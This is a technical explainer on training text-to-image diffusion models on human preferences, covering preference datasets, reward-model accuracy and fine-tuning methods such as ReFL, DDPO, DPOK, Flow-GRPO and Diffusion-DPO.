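# Training text-to-image diffusion models on human preferences

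## How diffusion models make images and how human choices become a score

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most well-known ones, including Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and FLUX, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. Since 2023, researchers have added a stage borrowed from language models, in which people compare images made from the same prompt and their choices guide further training, or fine-tuning. Researchers can train the image model directly on these choices, but more often they first use them to train a reward model, a separate network that gives an image and its prompt a single score.

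### From noise to image

During training, a program takes a captioned image, adds a random amount of noise to it, and has a neural network predict the noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, the latent, rather than on pixels. If $z_0$ is the clean latent and $\epsilon$ is noise from a normal distribution, the noisy latent at noise level $t$ is

$$z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t \epsilon,$$

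where $a_t$ shrinks and $b_t$ grows as $t$ rises, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $z_t$, $t$ and the caption $c$, and training lowers the average squared error of its prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right].$$

To make a new image, the program starts with pure random noise, has the network predict the noise in it, and subtracts part of that prediction. It repeats this step, often 20 to 50 times, and a decoder then turns the final latent into pixels. Starting from different noise gives a different image for the same prompt, so people can always be given several images to choose between. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use flow matching, a closely related method in which the network learns a velocity that moves noise toward an image, normally without adding randomness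 after the start.

This loss doesn't take into account whether people like the images. A network that minimised it perfectly would reproduce captioned web images in the proportions in which they occur, including badly composed ones. But people who write prompts want different images. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the captions of amateur photographs (a man riding a bike past a train) with what users request (a panda bear as a mad scientist). *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the faults that follow from the mismatch: objects in the wrong number or with the wrong attributes, missing or duplicated limbs, styles that most people dislike, and harmful content.

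Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a learned score in place of the old target. In the formulation of Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, fine-tuning looks for the model $p_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,\;x \sim p_\theta(\cdot|c)}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot|c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|c)\right).$$

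The expectation is the average score $r$ of the images $x$ that the model makes for prompts $c$. The term after the minus sign is the KL penalty. It is the average, over images that the trained model makes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an image's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the copy from before fine-tuning. The penalty is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on images that the reference model would rarely make. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the score. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to comparisons between ordinary outputs of existing models, and nobody has checked its scores on images far from those.

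### From choices to a score

The raw material for $r$ is a record of who preferred what, not a set of marks out of ten. Most reward models in this field bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one image to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\left(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\right), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

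Suppose image A has a score of 2.3 and image B a score of 1.3. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The prediction would be 50% for a difference of 0, 88% for 2, and 95% for 3. Training minimises the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c))$, where $x_w$ is the image the person chose and $x_l$ is the other one. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the training step pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the step pushes the scores closer together, nearly three times as hard.

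The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a score has no natural zero, and the comparisons don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. The formula also ignores who is choosing. A 73% chance that A is preferred may mean that each person would pick A about 73% of the time, or that 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B.

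### Who chose, and between what

Three groups published datasets of choices, with scorers to match, in the spring of 2023.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, collected human choices from the Stable Foundation Discord server, where a bot ran Stable Diffusion on users' prompts. The bot usually returned four images, and a user who wanted a refined version of one sent that image back, which left a record of the choice. The researchers extracted 25,205 of these choices, made by 2,659 users over 98,807 images. Their Human Preference Score (HPS) builds on CLIP, a model that turns an image and a text into two vectors that point in similar directions when the text fits the image. They fine-tuned CLIP to move the chosen image's vector towards the prompt's and the rejected images' vectors away from it. The score is the cosine of the angle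 between the image and prompt vectors, times 100. Wu and colleagues warn that the choosers were a small and particular group, many of them experienced users whose prompts were probably tuned to Stable Diffusion.

Xu and colleagues instead paid annotators to judge images. They took prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts. They recruited the annotators through a data company, trained them on written criteria and had inspectors check the work. An annotator rated each image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images for that prompt from best to worst. Each ranking yields between six and 36 pairs, depending on the number of images. In two months, the team collected 136,892 pairs over 8,878 prompts. Their scorer, ImageReward, builds on BLIP, which lets text and image features interact inside the network,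 whereas CLIP keeps them separate until the end. A small output network then produces the score. The model overfitted quickly, and the team got its best result by freezing 70% of the layers.

Kirstain and colleagues thought the best judge of an image was the person who wanted it, so they built a web app and recruited users through social media. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again. The version of the Pick-a-Pic dataset used for the published results has 583,747 such examples from 4,375 users. PickScore is a larger CLIP model fine-tuned on these examples with the Bradley-Terry loss, with a tie counting as half a preference for each image. Training took less than an hour on eight processors.

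Later in 2023, *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the HPS data to 798,090 choices, made by 57 paid contractors. The choices cover about 434,000 images, some generated by nine models and some real photographs. The researchers used ChatGPT to remove style words from the prompts, because 28.5% of the prompts in DiffusionDB named the website ArtStation and about 15% named the painter Greg Rutkowski. HPS v2 is again a fine-tuned CLIP. The researchers also found that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic use prompts that recur more than 50 times, which makes that dataset less varied than its size suggests. However, PickScore's training gives frequent prompts less weight.

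### What the accuracy figures mean

Researchers usually test a scorer on image pairs outside its training data, measuring how often it gives the higher score to the image a person preferred. ImageReward does so 65.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for unmodified CLIP and 50% for guessing. Its accuracy is close to the 65.3% rate at which Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other, though that figure comes from a separate set of 40 prompts.

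A scorer can match individual annotators more than 65% of the time even when annotators agree with each other only 65% of the time. If just under 78% of annotators favoured the same image in each pair, two random annotators would agree about 65% of the time, but a scorer that always chose the majority's favourite would match a random annotator just under 78% of the time. If annotators were unanimous on 31% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree about 65% of the time, but no scorer could match a random annotator more often than that. The real ceiling is somewhere between 65% and 78%.

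A scorer's accuracy depends on the task. When choosing from up to four images, HPS matched the user's pick 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for human participants and 26.1% for guessing. HPS v2 reaches 83.3% on its own test pairs, where one annotator agrees with another 78.1% of the time and with the average ranking 85.0% of the time. These pairs are easier because they compare strong image models with weak ones. Annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the older GLIDE, but on 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4. In fine-tuning, a scorer must rank many images from one model, so the 65.2% figure is a better guide to the difficulty of that task.

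PickScore reaches 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for chance. (Chance exceeds 50% because ties earn partial credit.) Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman performance, but in a narrow sense. The correct answer is the choice of the user who wrote the prompt, and the experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, didn't know what that user had in mind. The result therefore shows that PickScore predicts the user's choice better than other people do, not that it judges images better. The test set has 500 examples, so each percentage has a sampling error of about two points, and PickScore's lead over the experts is only 2.5 points.

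A scorer is also less accurate at predicting the choices of people outside the group it was trained on. On Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward gets 61.1%, which is closer to chance than to PickScore's accuracy, and HPS gets 66.7%. The datasets differ in size, in who made the choices and in which models made the images, and Kirstain and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of these differences.

Even so, the scorers were a clear advance on what came before. The standard measure of image quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real photographs and ignores the prompts. A lower FID is better. Kirstain and colleagues had experts rank images from nine systems on 100 photograph captions. The systems' win rates (the share of comparisons each one won) correlated at 0.917 with win rates from PickScore and at −0.900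 with win rates from FID, so the systems with better FID tended to be the ones people liked less. The nine systems were three models, each at three settings of guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling. More guidance gives more vivid images, which people tend to like but which resemble photographs less, so the researchers suspect that guidance explains much of the negative correlation. Xu and colleagues, who ranked six different models themselves, found a correlation with FID of 0.09. FID is therefore probably closer to being unrelated to people's preferences than to being reliably opposed to them.

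### One score for many people

If 60 people in 100 prefer image A and 40 prefer image B, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives A a score about 0.4 higher than B. An image model that maximises this score then makes A for everyone, including the 40 who prefer B. Dataset builders have mostly treated such disagreement as noise to remove. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair sent out for annotation, and kept only the pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95% for training. This filter gives cleaner labels by discarding the pairs on which people disagree. It did not cover the rest of the training data, which came from choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made on Discord.

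Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, measured what a shared score misses. Their scorer $s(x,c)$ rates an image on 50 dimensions, which they distilled from about 500 visual attributes such as art style, palette and mood. The score for user $u$ is a weighted sum,

$$r_u(x,c) = \lambda_u^\top s(x,c), \qquad \lambda_u = G + b_u,$$

where $G$ holds the weights common to all users and $b_u$ the user's departure from them. Fitting $b_u$ needs only that user's past choices and the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty that keeps $b_u$ small when there are few choices to go on. Across 631 Pick-a-Pic users, personal weights predicted about 77% of held-out choices and a common set of weights about 70%. The gain was at least 5.5 points even for users with only 11 to 20 training pairs.

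Much of the variation that looks like noise under a shared score is therefore stable taste. The size of the effect is less certain, because the Pick-a-Pic app keeps the winning image on screen for the next comparison, so a user's neighbouring pairs share images. If such neighbours fall on both sides of the split between training and test, some of the gain comes from familiar images. Bai and colleagues also used the personal scores to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 by adjusting the starting noise without changing the model. The steered images won 63.0% of comparisons with ordinary ones, but the judge was the language model GPT-5.5, working from a profile of each user's past choices, and no user saw the images. PickScore gave the steered image the higher score only 47.6% of the time, so any improvement did not show up in a general score.

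### Scorers built on vision-language models

Since 2025 the leading scorers have replaced CLIP and BLIP with vision-language models, which are large language models that also take images as input. Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B and trained it with HPD v3, a new dataset of 1.17 million comparisons that includes good photographs and images from newer models. HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each image, which reduces the effect of doubtful labels. The larger base model matters most. CLIP trained under the same conditions reached 63.5% accuracy on HPD v3, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3. *HPSv3++* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL-8B and adds 212,000 pairs that annotators labelled separately for following the prompt and for aesthetics.

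Accuracy in predicting human choices, in percent, on four test sets:

| Scorer | Base model | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPD v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | CLIP | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| HPS | CLIP | 61.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | CLIP | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
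| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0 | 70.5 | – | 86.7 |

Nearly all the progress is on the newest test set. On ImageReward's pairs, accuracy has risen by less than two points in three years, despite far larger models. There may be little more to predict, since annotators agree with each other only 65% of the time. The new test sets also contain fewer hard cases. *HPSv3++* reports 79.1% on aesthetics and 88.1% on following the prompt for its own data, after dropping every pair on which two automatic judges, one of them HPSv3, both contradicted the human label. This removed roughly 30% of the pairs, and some of the discarded labels surely reflected honest minority opinions.

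Other recent scorers write text before giving a score. *RationalRewards* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons in text first. It beats the open single-score models on three benchmarks and comes close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *RubricRM* (2026) describes a scorer that writes criteria for each case. Its developers also found mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, a popular test of about 1,700 comparisons, so small differences on that benchmark, including HPSv3++'s 5.5-point lead over HPSv3, call for some caution. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used the largest training set. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, they trained a 27-billion-parameter model on about 5 million votes from the public comparison site Arena, and found that even this many votes teach a scorer little about whether an image contains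 every object named in the prompt.

Su and colleagues tested that weakness by giving scorers one image with a correct and an incorrect caption. On simple spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 scored between 50% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. HPSv3 scored 85.9%, but the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no preference training, scored 97.0%. Su and colleagues attribute the gap to damage from preference training, but Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL as HPSv3's base, so part of the gap may come from the different base models. A controlled experiment by Su and colleagues gives stronger evidence of such damage. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on ImageReward's data, and its visual understanding fell even when they updated only a small part of the network. They attribute the drop to training on pairs of images for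 one prompt, which usually differ in looks as well as content, so a scorer can get most pairs right on looks alone. When they mixed in pairs with one image and two prompts, where looks cannot help, the scorer improved at both understanding images and predicting preferences.

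## Fine-tuning an image model to raise its score

Reinforcement learning for language models depends on a number that diffusion models don't supply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. Training can then make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A diffusion model can reach the same image through countless sequences of noisy images, and the probability of the finished image is an integral over all of them:

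$$p_\theta(x_0|c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\,dx_{1:T}.$$

Here $x_T$ is the starting noise, $x_0$ is the finished image, and the other $x_t$ are the noisy images in between. Nobody can compute this integral for a real image model. The methods for raising a model's score differ mainly in how they avoid computing it.

### Training on scored images

The simplest method keeps the ordinary denoising loss but gives some images more weight than others. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people mark about 27,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as good or bad matches for simple prompts, such as "Two blue dogs in the forest". They trained a scorer to predict these labels, then fine-tuned the image model on its own images, multiplying each image's loss by its score. A second loss term, on ordinary web images, kept the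 results natural. Nine raters judged each comparison with the original model, and in half of the comparisons at least seven of them found that the new images matched the prompt better. Image quality fell slightly. Wu and colleagues, who made HPS, instead used it to pick out the best and worst images for each prompt. They put the words "Weird image." in front of the captions of the worst and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on both kinds. During generation, the guidance step steers the tuned model away from whatever it has learned to associate with "Weird image." On 72 of 100 prompts, most of the five participants preferred the tuned model's image to the original's.

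Both methods use a fixed set of images made before fine-tuning starts. The score affects which images the model imitates, but the model gets no feedback on the images it makes during fine-tuning.

### ReFL: following the score's gradient

Xu and colleagues used ImageReward more directly. A reward model is a neural network, so backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. Continuing backpropagation into the image model gives the effect of a small change to each of that model's weights. Backpropagating through all 40 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so their method, reward feedback learning (ReFL), backpropagates through only one.

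In each round, the program picks a random step between the 30th and the 40th and denoises up to that point without tracking gradients. It then runs the chosen step with gradient tracking on and has the model estimate the finished image directly from there. ImageReward scores the estimate, and the gradient flows back through the single tracked step. Between these updates, the model also trains on ordinary captioned images, which slows overfitting.

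ReFL takes its gradient at late steps because early ImageReward scores carry little information about the final image. Xu and colleagues scored the estimated final image at every step, for many starting noises. Up to step 15, all the estimates scored low. Between steps 15 and 30 the better ones began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad. Using only the last step made training unstable and gave bad results. Because the layout of the image is mostly settled by the late steps, ReFL is probably better suited to improving details than composition.

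Human judges compared ReFL with three other ways of using ImageReward's scores, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives each method's win rate against the original model, in percent.

| Method | 466 real users' prompts | 90 difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| "Weird image." labels | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| Training on the top-scoring images, one round | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 39.5 | 43.3 |

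Reward-weighted training made the model worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which lie between 0 and 1, so the model still imitates bad images, only less strongly. Repeated training on top-scoring images also made the model worse, and by the third round its win rate on users' prompts had fallen to 21.0%. The comparison isn't neutral, since Xu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and Lee and colleagues had designed their method for short prompts about counts, colours and backgrounds. ReFL's gain is modest, since people still preferred the untuned model's image about four times in ten.

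### DDPO: treating each denoising step as an action

ReFL works only with a score that has a usable gradient. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which needs only the score's value, so any program can compute the score.

DDPO relies on the randomness in the standard diffusion sampler. At each step the network computes a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size $\sigma_t$ to get the next image. The probability of that step therefore has a simple formula:

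$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

So a program can compute the probability of each step in generating an image, but not the probability of the image itself. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score $r(x_0,c)$.

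The training rule follows in a few lines. Write $\tau$ for the whole path from $x_T$ to $x_0$. Its probability is $p(x_T)$ times the product of the step probabilities, and the average score is the integral of $p_\theta(\tau|c)\,r(x_0,c)$ over all paths. For any probability, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, which turns the gradient of this integral back into an average over paths:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau|c)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\right].$$

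The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because its probability doesn't depend on the weights $\theta$. To estimate the gradient, the program makes some images, scores them and averages the last bracket. Each term in the sum moves the network's mean toward the image the sampler drew at that step, in proportion to the final score. In practice, Black and colleagues first subtract the average score for the prompt and divide by the standard deviation. An image with a below-average score for its prompt then moves the means away from the path that produced it, which reward-weighted training cannot do.

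The formula holds only for images made with the current weights, so without a correction each batch can be used for only one update. To get four updates from every 256 images, the researchers multiply each term by an importance weight, $p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)/p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)$, which corrects for the images having come from a slightly older version of the model. This correction becomes less reliable as the two versions drift apart. Clipping therefore removes a denoising step from the update once its importance weight moves outside the range from 0.9999 to 1.0001 in the direction the score favours. This range is far narrower than is usual in reinforcement learning.

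Black and colleagues tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three kinds of reward. The first was the image's file size after JPEG compression, which the model was trained to either minimize or maximize. Captions rarely mention file size, so a prompt can't specify it. The second was an aesthetic score from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. The third was how closely a description of the image by LLaVA, a vision-language model, matched the prompt. The prompts here paired 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes.

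For small files, the tuned model removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained. For large files, it added fine noise and sharp edges, and for a high aesthetic score, it turned natural-looking pictures into artistic drawings. DDPO reached higher scores than reward-weighted training on file size and aesthetics for the same number of scored images. DDPO also collects fresh images much more often, which could have explained its lead, so the researchers tried reward-weighted training with more frequent collection. This helped up to a point, but the scores never matched DDPO's. All these comparisons measure how well a method raises a given score. With longer training, the scores rose while the images deteriorated, so the researchers hand-picked their example images from earlier checkpoints.

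In the LLaVA experiment, the original model never managed some of the prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". It improved on that prompt because it was also learning from other animals and activities. Trained on that prompt alone, it would probably never have improved, because every attempt would have failed equally. The model also improved on prompts outside the training set, including new animals, new activities such as taking an exam and, to a lesser extent, everyday objects. But nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, though nobody had asked for that. Black and colleagues offer two untested explanations: pictures of animals doing human things may be mostly cartoons in the original training data, or LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily.

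### DPOK: adding a KL penalty

DDPO as Black and colleagues ran it has no KL penalty. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, derived the same gradient independently and added one. The obstacle is again the probability of the finished image, which appears in the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Fan and colleagues proved that a sum over steps bounds this divergence from above:

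$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_0|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)\right) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\right)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the divergence between the two models' whole paths, given that both start from the same kind of noise. Looking only at the final image discards information about the path, which can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, so keeping the sum small keeps the final images close to the reference model's. Each term is easy to compute because it compares two Gaussians with the same spread and equals $\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2$. The penalty can be larger than necessary, since it is still positive for a model that reaches exactly the same images by different paths.

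Fan and colleagues first tested DPOK by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time, with ImageReward as the score. They compared it with reward-weighted training that used the same number of images and its own KL penalty. Eight raters preferred DPOK's images for both their match with the prompt and their quality. Given the prompt "Four roses", which is also a brand of whiskey, the original model tended to draw whiskey. After training on this prompt, the model drew flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

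Training on many prompts at once gave smaller gains. On 104 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55, while the score from a separate aesthetic predictor rose only from 5.39 to 5.43. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.33 means people should prefer the new image about 58% of the time. That would be a modest improvement, and the estimate relies on the same scorer and prompts used in training.

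### Flow-GRPO: randomness for deterministic models

DDPO and DPOK both need random steps. Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally have none, because the starting noise determines the whole path, so there are no step probabilities to raise or lower. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise during sampling and correcting for it. In their notation $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, and a noisy image is $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$. The normal sampler follows the learned velocity, $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$. The random version is

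$$dx_t = \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\left(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\right)\right]dt + \sigma_t\,dw,$$

where $dw$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The velocity is the model's estimate of $\epsilon-x_0$, and substituting this into $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ leaves just $\epsilon$, the noise in the current image. Since $t$ is falling, the extra term removes some of that noise, and $\sigma_t\,dw$ puts new noise in its place. Liu and colleagues proved that the two effects balance, so the images at each noise level have the same distribution as before. Individual paths now vary, and each step is a Gaussian with a computable probability, as in DDPO.

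The balance is exact only for infinitely small steps. With 40 steps, images from the random and the normal sampler look the same, but with 10 steps the random sampler's images are blurred, with shifted colours. Liu and colleagues train on 10-step images and use 40 steps for the finished model. This makes training more than four times faster without lowering the final score, probably because training compares each image only with others that have the same defects.

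The competition is the "group relative" part of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model makes a group of images, 24 in these experiments, and each image gets an advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a group of four images has rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Each image's advantage replaces its reward in DDPO's sum, with the same value at every step on the image's path. Training makes the first two images less probable and the last two more probable. If all four had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update.

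As *CANDOR* (2026) points out, the released code differs slightly from this formula because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch of prompts. The difference matters when a group's rewards are nearly equal. Under the published formula, rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give the same advantages as in the example, so trivial differences count as much as large ones, whereas in the code they have little effect.

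### Rules and preferences as rewards

In its best-known results, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about the number, colour and position of objects, from 63% to 95%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84%. Accuracy at writing requested text inside an image rose from 59% to 92%. Neither task's reward involves human preferences. For GenEval, an object detector finds the objects and a program checks them against the prompt, so a picture with three giraffes instead of four gets 0.75 for its count. For text, the reward falls as the number of letters that need correcting rises.

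Such rules have an advantage over learned scorers because whether a picture contains four giraffes doesn't depend on raters' tastes. But they cover very little, since an ugly picture can have the correct count, and they repeat the detector's mistakes. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, found that before fine-tuning, the model draws "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector labels "teddy bear", so the checker marks every attempt wrong.

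In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues trained on a preference scorer instead, PickScore, and the average PickScore on test prompts rose from 21.72 to 23.31. On a separate set of prompts, the score from ImageReward, which was not used in training, also rose, from 0.87 to 1.28. The rise in both scores is better evidence than a rise in PickScore alone, but both scorers learned from similar choices, and no people compared the images. The jump from 63% to 95% is therefore strong evidence that reinforcement learning can train a flow-matching model, but it doesn't show much about human preferences as a training signal.

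The effect of training on GenEval also varies by skill. Zhang and Liu generated 32 images per prompt before and after training and marked them under a slightly stricter rule. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the original model already succeeded at least once on 347 of 353 prompts. The trained model succeeded in one try as often as the original did in four to ten, so training mostly made existing successes more reliable. For spatial relations, the original model placed objects correctly in 16% of its images and the trained one in 94%. The trained model also solved all 31 spatial prompts on which the original had failed in all 32 images. Zhang and Liu's explanation is that many prompts fail for the same reason, so successes on some of them repair the others, which resembles what Black and colleagues saw with the dolphin. The skill also carries over to new objects.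 When Liu and colleagues trained a model on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, accuracy on those 20 rose from 64% to 90%.

Work since Flow-GRPO has mainly made this kind of training faster. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 follow-up papers. These often change the rule that every step of a path gets the same advantage, since early steps settle the layout and late ones refine details. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) presents a version that credits each step with its own improvement in the estimated reward and learns from fewer images. Other methods let several images share their early steps and then branch, so that differences in the final reward must come from what happened after the split. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 97% on GenEval after 3,800 training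 steps for one such method, TempFlow-GRPO, against 95% after 5,600 for Flow-GRPO. Another method, AWM, matches Flow-GRPO's results 8 to 24 times faster. A few groups have changed the reward itself. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) replaces the outside scorer with a measure of the image model's own confidence, which removes human choices from the training signal.

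## Fine-tuning directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images

DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO all need a scorer to judge the images that the model makes during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, needs no scorer because it trains the model on the preference pairs themselves. Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models later that year as Diffusion-DPO, which is now the usual baseline for training on a fixed set of image pairs.

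### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty. For any score $r$, the model that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$p^*(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the image's score. If $\beta$ is 0.5, an image that scores one point more than another gains a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, over it. The constant $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over all possible images. Solving the equation for the score gives

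$$r(x,c) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)} + \beta\log Z(c).$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which is high for images that the trained model makes more readily than the reference model did. The second term is the same for every image with the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. Replacing $p^*$ with the model in training, $p_\theta$, gives the DPO loss:

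$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w|c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l|c)}\right)\right].$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, except that the image model itself now supplies the score.

A diffusion model cannot supply the probability of a finished image, so Diffusion-DPO, like DPOK, works with whole denoising paths. Each log-ratio becomes an average over the paths by which the model could have reached the image. The loss then applies the function $-\log\sigma$ to an average over many paths and all their steps, which takes too much computation to repeat for every update. Because this function curves upward, by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. For score differences of 0 and 2, the loss at their average is 0.31, while the average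 of the two losses is 0.41. Diffusion-DPO minimises an average of losses, which is an upper bound on the original loss that a program can estimate from one random step at a time.

Even one step requires a noisy image from a path that the model would have taken to the given picture, and there is no simple way to sample such a path. Diffusion-DPO instead adds random noise to the finished picture, as in ordinary training. The reference model learned to undo exactly this kind of noise, so the substitute is reasonable at first, but it becomes less accurate as fine-tuning changes the model. Each step's log-ratio then reduces to a difference between squared errors in predicting the noise. Write

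$$\Delta(x) = \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

for the amount by which the trained model's error on an image is smaller than the reference model's. In the version that Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, give, the final loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta T\lambda(t)\left(\Delta(x_w)-\Delta(x_l)\right)\right)\right],$$

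where $T$ is the number of steps and $\lambda(t)$ is a weight that most implementations keep constant. The loss falls when the error on the preferred image, measured against the reference model, improves more than the error on the rejected one.

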